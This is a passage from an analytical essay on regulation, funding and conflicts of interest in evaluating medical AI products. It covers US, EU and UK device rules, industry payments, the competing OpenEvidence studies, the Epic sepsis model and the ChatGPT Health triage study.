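Part 54 mostly doesn't cover the people who make such choices. A company's data scientists can train the model, choose the test images and analyse the results without being investigators, as long as they don't treat or evaluate patients. If AIxMed had used the study of its urine test in an application, the two employees who did all the formal analysis could have been in this position. Part 54 also doesn't apply to a paper unless someone uses it in an application, which leaves out most benchmarks, preprints and company blog posts.

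The rule was written in the 1990s, when the typical study was a trial of a drug or an implant, so its focus on doctors was reasonable. In many AI studies, doctors have a smaller role and the company's engineers have more influence on the result.

### Europe and the UK

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation of whether a device is safe and does what they claim. The evaluation must cover both favourable and unfavourable data, which can come from the manufacturer's own studies, published papers or, in some cases, studies of an equivalent device.

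For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body then checks the evidence. Notified bodies are organisations, mostly private companies, that national authorities have approved to do this. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which therefore has a financial interest in keeping the manufacturer as a customer. The FDA also charges manufacturers fees, but they can't take their application to another agency instead. The regulation limits shopping around by banning manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once and requiring them to declare earlier refusals.

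Annex XV of the regulation sets rules for clinical investigations, studies that test a device on people. The study plan must briefly explain how the study is financed, and the final report must include any negative findings. The sponsor must send the report to the national authorities within a year of the study's end, whatever the result, and it should eventually become public. In principle, this deals with unpublished failures better than anything in Part 54. But a test on stored scans usually isn't a clinical investigation. A company that gets a bad result from such a test should include it in the clinical evaluation, but doesn't have to publish it.

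Unlike the American rules, the regulation sets no monetary thresholds for investigators' financial interests. It requires manufacturers to publish a summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and the highest-risk devices, so hospitals can't read the evidence that the notified body reviewed for most AI software.

The rules in Great Britain come from the older EU directives that the 2017 regulation replaced. Manufacturers still need a clinical evaluation, and "approved bodies" do the work of the EU's notified bodies. But these rules put a lot of software in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer certifies its own product and no outside body checks the evidence. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates devices, has been planning to move some of this software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts many devices that have been through the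 EU process, while Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

### Products outside device law

A company doesn't have to show a device regulator any evidence if its product isn't legally a device. In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list the four tests that the software must meet:

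- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from lab tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

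The FDA loosened its interpretation in January 2026. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the test on professional judgment, but the agency will no longer enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and it passes the other tests, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). Small differences between products can decide whether the rules apply, as in these examples from the FDA presentation:

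| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the scan itself |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

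Tools such as OpenEvidence and DR. INFO, which answer clinicians' questions from the medical literature, could plausibly pass all four tests, although this depends on what each feature does. (Kenya's regulator, applying its own rules, decided that AI Consult was outside its scope.)

For a product to pass the test on independent review, the FDA recommends that the company explain in plain language what data it used and what its validation studies found. The doctor using the product, rather than the FDA, then has to check the company's evidence. A busy doctor is unlikely to notice a weak comparator or a missing outcome, and can't demand the underlying data.

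Software for patients can't use this exemption, because it isn't for health professionals. The FDA's other digital health policies still apply to it, according to the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). For example, an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose is a device. But the 2016 law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also takes a light approach to some wellness products that measure things such as blood glucose, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

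It is harder to tell whether a consumer chatbot is a medical device. A product is a device only if it is intended for a medical purpose, and a company's claims are an important sign of what it intends. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore be outside device law even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms, while a chatbot sold for diagnosing those symptoms would probably be a device. Even if both ran on the same model and gave the same answers, only the company selling the diagnostic chatbot would have to consider the FDA's requirements for evidence.

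These boundaries could change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) says the FDA's discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and AI model providers, supports this approach but wants the FDA to exclude tools that don't meet the legal definition of a device.

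### How many authorised devices have been through trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They published the results in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
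| A peer-reviewed publication linked to the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial mainly about patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to manage daily activities. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly tested accuracy or another indirect measure. Industry led 32 of the 34 (94%).

These figures are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials by following registry links in the FDA's online device summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary didn't link to, including many that began after the device went on sale. They acknowledge that they may have missed some trials and didn't systematically look for unregistered studies.

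Other counts show that many devices without a registered trial do have some evidence. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that an earlier study of 903 AI devices found that 505 (55.9%) had clinical performance studies when the FDA cleared them. In radiology, Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only three of 1,059 devices, while Antonissen and colleagues found peer-reviewed evidence for about two-thirds of products on the European market. Much of that evidence is about accuracy, though, and few devices have been shown to improve patients' health.

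Abulibdeh and colleagues think the evidence is too optimistic because industry dominates the trials. They may be right, but the 94% figure doesn't establish it, since device law makes manufacturers responsible for producing evidence. The more worrying finding is how little the manufacturers had to show. A company can meet the 510(k) standard without testing whether patients do better, and once its product is on sale, it has little financial reason to run a trial that might find no benefit.

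Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. If software measures the size of a heart chamber and doctors already know how to use those measurements, showing that they are accurate may be enough. The case for a trial is stronger when the software changes what doctors do, because additional findings can lead to unnecessary treatment as well as earlier treatment.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of testing. Companies would test the software on varied stored data before clearance, run a study of at least 500 people in normal care around the time of clearance, and then run a trial of patient outcomes with at least 2,000 people. A trial of 2,000 is too small for many products. If 2% of patients have a bad outcome and the software halves this to 1%, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have only about a 45% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.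 The AI Consult trial enrolled more than 9,000 patients and was still too small to detect a modest benefit.

### Payments to doctors and hospitals

Another US law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, makes some companies report their payments to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals, whether or not the payments relate to a study. The act, part of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, covers meals and travel as well as consulting fees and research money. The reports appear in a database called Open Payments, one of the public records that researchers can use to check authors' declarations.

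David-Dan Nguyen and colleagues used the database to add up payments by makers of AI devices. Of the $179 million total for 2017 to 2023, $120.2 million was for general payments, such as consulting fees and meals, and $59.1 million was for research, according to AuntMinnie. General payments doubled from $6.6 million in 2017 to $13.3 million in 2023, but they must have averaged about $20 million a year in between to reach the reported total.

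Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, found only $59.3 million in general payments over the same seven years. They counted payments to clinicians but not hospitals, and for companies with many products they included only payments linked to an AI device. Their figures for 2017 and 2023 ($5.3 million and $14.5 million) are close to those of Nguyen and colleagues, so nearly all the gap comes from the five years in between. A few large payments that only one team counted could explain the gap.

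Most of the payments to individuals were small. The $59.3 million went to 46,315 clinicians, an average of about $1,280 each over seven years, and 97% of them received food or drink. Among cardiologists, half of the payments were for $21 or less. Few of these clinicians would come near the FDA's $25,000 threshold, though a small number received far more than the average. A free meal is unlikely to change the result of a trial, but it may help a company's representative get a doctor to try the product.

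The database also has large gaps. Nguyen and colleagues could link only 79 of 846 authorised AI devices (9.3%) to any payment. Some manufacturers of the other devices probably paid nobody, but some may not have had to report. According to Palmer (2025, *As medical AI use grows, industry payments to providers remain opaque*), companies have to report only if they make products that need FDA approval or notification and that Medicare, Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program pays for. Hospitals often buy radiology software out of their general budgets, so it can be unclear whether the manufacturer has to report payments.

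Nguyen started the research after a set of cancer guidelines recommended an AI tool for prostate cancer. He searched Open Payments for payments by the tool's maker and found none. He could conclude very little from this, because the FDA hadn't authorised the tool at that point, so the company might not have had to report any payments it had made.

The reporting rules also leave out payments to hospital administrators, even though administrators often sit on the committees that choose AI products. Genevieve Kanter, one of Nguyen's co-authors, has suggested extending the rules to products that don't need FDA authorisation and has raised the question of payments to people other than clinicians. Covering these products and people would be more useful for health AI than lowering the dollar limits, since the main problem is that the rules exclude whole groups of both.

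### Who comments on the rules

Companies also try to influence the rules. In 2019, the FDA invited public comments on how it should regulate changes to AI devices already on sale. Smith, Abhari and colleagues (2020), in *Industry ties and evidence in public comments on the FDA framework*, examined 125 of the comments and found that at least 79 (63%) came from companies or from people and groups with financial ties to industry.

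Sixty-four of the 79 comments with ties came from industry itself, where the interest was obvious. None of the other 15 disclosed their ties, which Smith and colleagues found by searching company websites, recent publications and Open Payments. They could confirm that a commenter had no ties in only ten cases and couldn't tell in the remaining 36, so the true share with ties may be higher than 63%.

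Only 17 of the 125 comments cited any scientific papers, and commenters with industry ties were no less likely to cite them than the others. Smith and colleagues didn't examine whether those with ties argued for weaker rules, and they don't know how much the comments influenced the FDA. They recommended that the agency ask all commenters to declare their interests.

The same question matters for the FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI, which drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*) from patients and healthcare providers as well as device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). A doctor who argues for lighter rules may be drawing on experience with patients, paid work advising a developer, or both. If the doctor doesn't declare the paid role, FDA staff would have to search for such ties themselves, as Smith and colleagues did.

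## Ways to fund a study and limit the company's control over it

A company and outside researchers can go further than journals and regulators require by agreeing on terms that prevent the company from making some of the decisions about a study. Each safeguard covers only certain decisions, so a study can have several and still favour the product.

### Safeguards and what they control

The most basic safeguard is a contract that lets the outside researchers publish whatever they find. Companies usually want to read the draft first to check for trade secrets, which is reasonable if the contract sets a deadline and rules out a veto. The contract should also guarantee the researchers the data access that the ICMJE asks for. The company then can't keep a bad result from being published, but it can still choose which researchers to approach and refuse to take part in studies it doesn't like.

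A company can effectively stop a study of its clinical chatbot by refusing access. To test hundreds of questions efficiently, researchers need an API, a connection that lets their own program send the questions. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that makers of these chatbots typically don't offer one. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the company would grant access case by case, and only if it could "be very vocal about giving them notes" on the method. Such notes can be useful because the company knows its product, but researchers who need its permission may find them hard to ignore.

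The research network ARISE got access by being open about its own test. It first tested the chatbots for harmful advice by typing in questions by hand. It then published sample cases, its grading rubric and its code. Its next analysis included API results from four companies, among them OpenEvidence. UpToDate Expert AI, a rival tool, wasn't in that analysis.

A contract could also require the company to report the study's main result in any announcement. OpenEvidence (2026) promoted the ARISE study with the headline that physicians had chosen its tool over all other AI chatbots combined. The claim rests on a part of the study that measured popularity, because doctors could use any tool they liked. The study found no significant differences in harmful errors among the four clinical tools.

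An outside steering committee approves the design and any later changes. It can reject an outdated comparator or decide what to do if the company wants to switch models during the study. But if the company appoints the members, it can pick people who share its idea of a good test. The committee also can't force a rival company to provide access to its product.

Registering the plan publicly exposes later changes but doesn't make the plan fair, since a company can register a comparison with a weak rival and follow it exactly. Registration is also easier to abuse with software, because a company can test its product on stored cases before writing the plan. An outsider can prevent this by keeping the test cases from the company until the plan is public.

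In a blinded outside analysis, a statistician from outside the company analyses the results without knowing which product is which. *JAMA*'s old rule required an academic statistician but not blinding. Blinding stops the statistician from favouring a product when deciding, for example, which ratings to throw out. It can't correct for an unfair choice of questions or patients.

Releasing the data and code lets anyone repeat the analysis or try a different one. But, as with OpenAI's benchmarks, outsiders are limited to the cases the team chose, and developers can tune their models to the published questions.

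When a foundation pays, as the Gates Foundation did for the AI Consult trial in Kenya, the funder usually doesn't profit from a good result. But the researchers may still need the company's product, data or technical help, and the company can attach conditions to providing them.

### How the safeguards worked in the OpenEvidence comparison

The June 2026 study in which Feng and colleagues compared OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models used some of these safeguards. None of the authors had an affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company did several of the jobs:

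| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Proposing the study | OpenEvidence |
| Planning the data collection | OpenEvidence and the researchers |
| Supplying the main set of questions | OpenEvidence |
| Emailing physicians and collecting ratings | OpenEvidence |
| Paying the physicians | OpenEvidence |
| Planning the statistics | The researchers |
| Analysing the results | Feng |
| Writing the paper | The researchers |

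The raters didn't know which systems they were comparing, so they couldn't deliberately favour the company that was paying them. Prespecifying the analysis and releasing the ratings and code also made it hard to pick a flattering method or hide a statistical mistake.

Feng analysed the results with the systems' names hidden, but could have identified OpenEvidence by counting comparisons, because the study was designed to include it in more of them (742) than any other system (508 to 539). This probably made little difference, because the analysis plan left few decisions to make.

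The paper doesn't mention a steering committee, a public registration or a contract protecting the right to publish. There was also little time for outsiders to review the design. According to Palmer, OpenEvidence contacted the researchers three days after an unfavourable study came out on 12 June. The company began emailing physicians on 16 June, so the company and the researchers seem to have had about a day to agree on how to collect the data.

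OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 24.7 points on questions from its own users (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8) and by 14.1 points on HealthBench questions (3.3 to 25.3). These leads reflect doctors' preferences, not the share of correct answers. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won about 45 of every 100 accuracy comparisons, lost 15 and tied 40. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that doctors called "much better", OpenEvidence's overall lead on its users' questions fell to 9.6 points.

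The doctors had no answer key. They typically took about two minutes to compare two answers on five measures, which is too little time to check many facts. Their ratings probably show which answer seemed more accurate to a specialist. That is useful, but the doctors could easily have missed a confidently stated mistake, however well the study was blinded.

Of the 149 raters, 52.3% had OpenEvidence accounts. These account holders may have liked its style of answer because they were used to it, or even recognised it. To check this, Feng and colleagues compared ratings from doctors with and without accounts, this time including ratings from doctors who also saw the answers' citations. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 points among the other doctors, so familiarity may explain part of the lead, but not most of it.

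The exact share of account holders among the raters has little effect on the combined lead. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of physicians use its tool, according to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. If 40% of the raters had been account holders, the combined lead would have been about 27 points instead of 28.

It's harder to know how the doctors who took part differed from those who didn't. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.2% completed the survey. Doctors who disliked the company, including those without accounts, could have ignored its email.

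The most serious remaining problem is probably that the main questions came from one week of queries to OpenEvidence, and doctors may already send it the kinds of questions it answers well. The HealthBench questions are a useful check because the company didn't supply them, but the company collected ratings for them through the same survey.

The settings of the rival models also matter. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. In the few comparisons where GPT-5.5 gave the longer answer, it wasn't behind on accuracy. The researchers had given the general models little instruction beyond the question, so asking for more detail might have helped. Length doesn't explain all of OpenEvidence's lead, though, because it led by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter.

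Readers also can't tell exactly which version of OpenEvidence won. The paper identifies it only as the one available through the API on 15 June, because the company gave no version number. An outside committee could have asked for one and checked whether the API gave the same answers as the public website.

### The study that found the opposite

*General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, the unfavourable study by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against three general models. The researchers came from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The table combines details from Feng and colleagues, Spichak and Dennstädt's *Medicine*.

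| | OpenEvidence-supported study | NYU-led study |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' real questions | 620 from OpenEvidence users | 100 from users of NYU's internal GPT |
| Benchmark questions | 187 from HealthBench | 500 from HealthBench, 500 from the exam-style MedQA |
| Doctors who rated answers | 149, matched to questions by specialty | 12, with no known matching |
| How they rated them | Chose the better of two | Scored each from 1 to 4 |
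| General models | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Result on real questions | OpenEvidence led by 24.7 points on accuracy | OpenEvidence 3.24, general models 3.52 to 3.62 |
| Result on HealthBench | OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points on accuracy | OpenEvidence 62.6, general models 77.0 to 88.0 |
| Release of real questions | All | A sample |

Neither Palmer nor Spichak names a funder for the NYU-led study. OpenEvidence didn't give the team an API, so they had to type every question into the clinical tools by hand. The raters were blinded.

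In both studies, the real questions came from users of the kind of tool that performed better, and doctors may use the two kinds differently. Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions and that the questions in the other study were far longer. But the 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues printed are each one sentence or less, so length may not be the main difference.

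The studies' results also differ on HealthBench, so the source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement. The grading method may matter more there. In the NYU-led study, a panel of three AI models graded the HealthBench answers, while Feng and colleagues used doctors. Feng and colleagues also tried AI judges on their own study's answers and found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. However, the AI judges generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, so biased AI judges may not explain the difference either. Doctors could compare the NYU team's HealthBench answers in pairs to test the effect of grading.

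OpenEvidence had another explanation, which was that the general models had seen the public benchmarks' answers during training. The study's peer reviewers had raised this problem too, and the NYU team added the 100 unpublished questions in response. OpenEvidence scored lower on those as well. (By September its own Darwin model had a perfect score on MedQA, according to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.)

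OpenEvidence also accused the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest and asked the journal to retract the paper. It said the team had wanted its API for a competing medical AI, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. A team building its own tool could want OpenEvidence to do badly, and TechTarget reported that the paper suggested hospitals develop their own models. But OpenEvidence had a more direct interest in the later study, which tested its own product.

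I don't think either study settles which kind of tool is more accurate. The company-supported one had many more raters and released more of its data, while the NYU-led one was free of the company's control. A fairer test would take half its questions from each source, have the same doctors rate all the answers, and have an outside group run the survey.

### Independent verification bodies and pooled funds

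Companies could be subject to standing rules about who tests their products, instead of negotiating safeguards for each study. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for AI in general. Licensed groups of experts, called independent verification organisations, would check whether an AI system meets set requirements.

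An evaluator has its own conflict of interest if the companies it evaluates choose and pay it, because a lenient evaluator will tend to get more work. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they didn't get the top rating. Europe's notified bodies have a similar conflict.

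Shopping around for an evaluator is a problem even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a weak product has a 30% chance of passing any one evaluator's test, and the results are independent. A company that tries three evaluators and publishes only the best result has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7^3) of getting a pass to show its customers.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund, whose administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or inadequate qualifications, but couldn't choose its own. Evaluators would record their plans before testing and be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. If a company withheld information, the evaluator could report that there wasn't enough evidence to judge the product.

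Pooled funding exists in other fields. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and separate committees oversee the research and review the results. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, but they still run their own trials. A fund that paid for testing health AI products would therefore take more control away from companies than drug regulation does.

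A pooled fund doesn't remove interests that all the contributing companies share. Makers of clinical chatbots might all prefer cheap accuracy tests to a trial that could find no benefit for patients, so someone without a stake in the industry should decide what to test.

The proposal is also weaker on publication than a good research contract. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits, plus anonymous findings from many evaluations. That would protect trade secrets, but a doctor choosing a chatbot needs to know what kinds of mistakes it made. (All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have an interest in a larger role for outside evaluators.)

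US laws are still far from this. California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 to recognise or approve verification organisations, but neither requires AI companies to use one. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, but the audits concern catastrophic risks, not errors such as a medical chatbot giving the wrong dose.

### Cost, trade secrets and speed

Companies have reasonable concerns about outside testing, including its cost. A fixed fee that a large technology company would hardly notice could be a serious expense for a start-up, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale. Companies could also make testing cheaper by providing APIs. At two minutes a question, typing the NYU team's 1,100 questions into each clinical tool by hand would take about 37 hours.

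Trade secrets are less of an obstacle when researchers only need to test a product's answers, because they don't have to see how it works. A company may still worry that a rival will use an API to copy its product, but a contract can limit the number of questions and ban copying. Researchers may need confidential details to find out why a product fails. Kalkar and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and secure environments that restrict copying, though they acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection is right. It has to be enough that companies will cooperate, but not so much that they can hide bad findings.

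Keeping up with new models is the hardest problem for trials that measure patients' health. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, one of the ARISE researchers, told Palmer that the technology changes faster than randomised trials can finish. Leading AI developers release a new model about every two months, and OpenEvidence announced three in September, less than three months after the June comparison.

Blinded comparisons of answers can keep up with product updates more easily. Feng and colleagues published theirs less than two weeks after OpenEvidence approached them, so blinding and outside analysis don't have to delay a product for months. An outside group could take longer to agree on a fair design once, then repeat the test with new questions for each major version.

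## What tests by outside researchers add, and where they go wrong

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that a sepsis warning system used at hundreds of US hospitals was much less accurate than its developer, Epic Systems, had said. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, which makes electronic health records, released the system in 2018. The software gives each patient a score every 15 minutes, and a high enough score sets off an alert.

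According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and tested its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold they chose, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It also raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

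Different definitions of sepsis probably explain much of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by ordering them. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. An alert is of little use once the doctor has started treatment, so the Michigan figure is more relevant to a hospital.

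Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold and that each hospital needs to set its own. But the threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have missed even more patients. The choice also doesn't affect the area under the curve, which covers every possible threshold. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That would be a benefit, but staff would have had to handle alerts in about 38 hospital stays for each of those patients (6,971 ÷ 183).

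In outside tests other than Michigan's, the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A review by Northwell Health researchers put the average at 0.65, TechTarget reports, so Michigan's result was fairly typical. But a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland found that patients got antibiotics faster with Epic's warning system, according to Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, so even a model that ranks patients poorly can sometimes prompt a doctor to act sooner.

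Becker's reports that Epic started work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, so the paper can't have prompted the decision. The new version, released in 2022, dealt with several of the criticisms. Hospitals train it on their own patients' data, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

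In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

| Area under the curve | Epic's figures | Michigan, 2021 | Four health systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | Not tested | 0.82–0.92 |

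This time the outside results roughly matched the company's, and at two of the four health systems they were better. Wong and Singh, who had criticised Epic's first model in the earlier study, also worked on this study of its second.

The second test was easier in some ways, because it used the definition of sepsis that Epic had used to train the model. It also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. At a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases, the model would have caught about 42% of all the sepsis cases at Michigan. Across the four systems, when the model was set to catch 60% of the cases included in the test, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

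### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how urgently it would tell invented patients to get care (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 30 cases, each with and without objective data such as lab results, and ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, producing 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made it hard to get care.

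ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The prompt required it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

The main finding was that ChatGPT Health rated emergencies too low in 33 of 64 responses (52%), all to four vignettes about two illnesses. It rated an asthma attack too low in 28 of 32 responses (88%), and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in five of 32 (16%). The 52% average therefore depends mostly on which illnesses the team happened to include. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) is typical of the coverage in emphasizing the overall figure.

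After a peer reviewer asked about the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original results would lower the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure measures how often the chatbot misses emergencies in real use, because the cases weren't a sample of what users ask.

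The 16 variants were a good test of whether irrelevant details change the advice. In borderline cases, for example, the advice changed in 13% of responses when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and in 3% otherwise. But 16 nearly identical asthma patients reveal little more about emergencies in general than one does. The same reviewer made a similar point before publication, writing that "the model performs better than originally presented in emergency cases". Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the emergency sample was small, but kept the 52% figure and argued that the failures were clear and could harm patients.

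The study also found that ChatGPT Health did not reliably show its crisis-line banner, which is supposed to appear when someone describes suicidal thoughts. Across seven cases involving such thoughts, each written in two versions, the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. In one case, it appeared every time when the prompt had no lab results and never when the prompt included normal ones. This finding doesn't depend on how anyone scored the chatbot's advice, so it is harder to dismiss than the 52%.

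### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse. The company told Medical Economics that it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the model's safety.

The objection is fair, since the prompt discouraged the chatbot from asking questions. But real conversations don't necessarily go better. Everyday users in the Oxford study did much worse than the chatbots alone because they left out details or misread the answers, according to Ranji in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Ramaswamy and colleagues had also argued in their reply to the reviewers that real patients give less complete information than a vignette does, so the true error rate was probably no lower than the one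 they found.

OpenAI is in the best position to settle this, because it can study how people really use the product. *Nature Medicine*'s editors asked the Mount Sinai team for data on real use, but the team had none.

### How the answer format affected the result

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a team led from Macquarie University in Sydney then tested how much the result depended on the format (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they instead gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had an AI model rewrite each vignette as a patient might word it, and a doctor checked the rewrites.

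| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format had little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on the figure for emergencies, which again comes from the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. In free text, the models often gave conditional advice. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two AI judges had to turn this advice into a letter and often chose C, which counted as a missed emergency. A patient who followed the advice might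 well have reached hospital in time.

The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with the team's own asthma case, three of the five models each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but in no more than six of 25 when they had to choose a letter. The first version of the paper concluded that natural conversation "rescues" the models' performance. After testing the original vignettes, Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that general claim and changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability".

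The models wrote new answers for each format, so the researchers can't tell how much the advice changed and how much only the scoring did. They acknowledge this, but elsewhere in the paper they still blame the measurement rather than the models.

The replication also contains evidence that ChatGPT Health was worse than other models on one case. The six models chose the emergency room in all 12 runs of the original prompt for the asthma patient with test results. ChatGPT Health chose C for the same prompt, and did so in 13 of the 16 variants. The format was identical, so it can't explain the difference, but the underlying model might, since the Mount Sinai team's log lists a version of GPT-5 mini.

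The asthma case without test results is weaker evidence. The Mount Sinai team had removed the measurements but still counted the case as an emergency, and the six other models chose the emergency room in only four of 12 runs. This case accounts for 15 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses. The doctor who checked answers for the Macquarie study didn't think either asthma case clearly needed the emergency room, although three Mount Sinai doctors had used clinical guidelines to classify both as emergencies. When doctors disagree about the right answer, part of a model's error rate reflects that disagreement.

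### What outsiders lack

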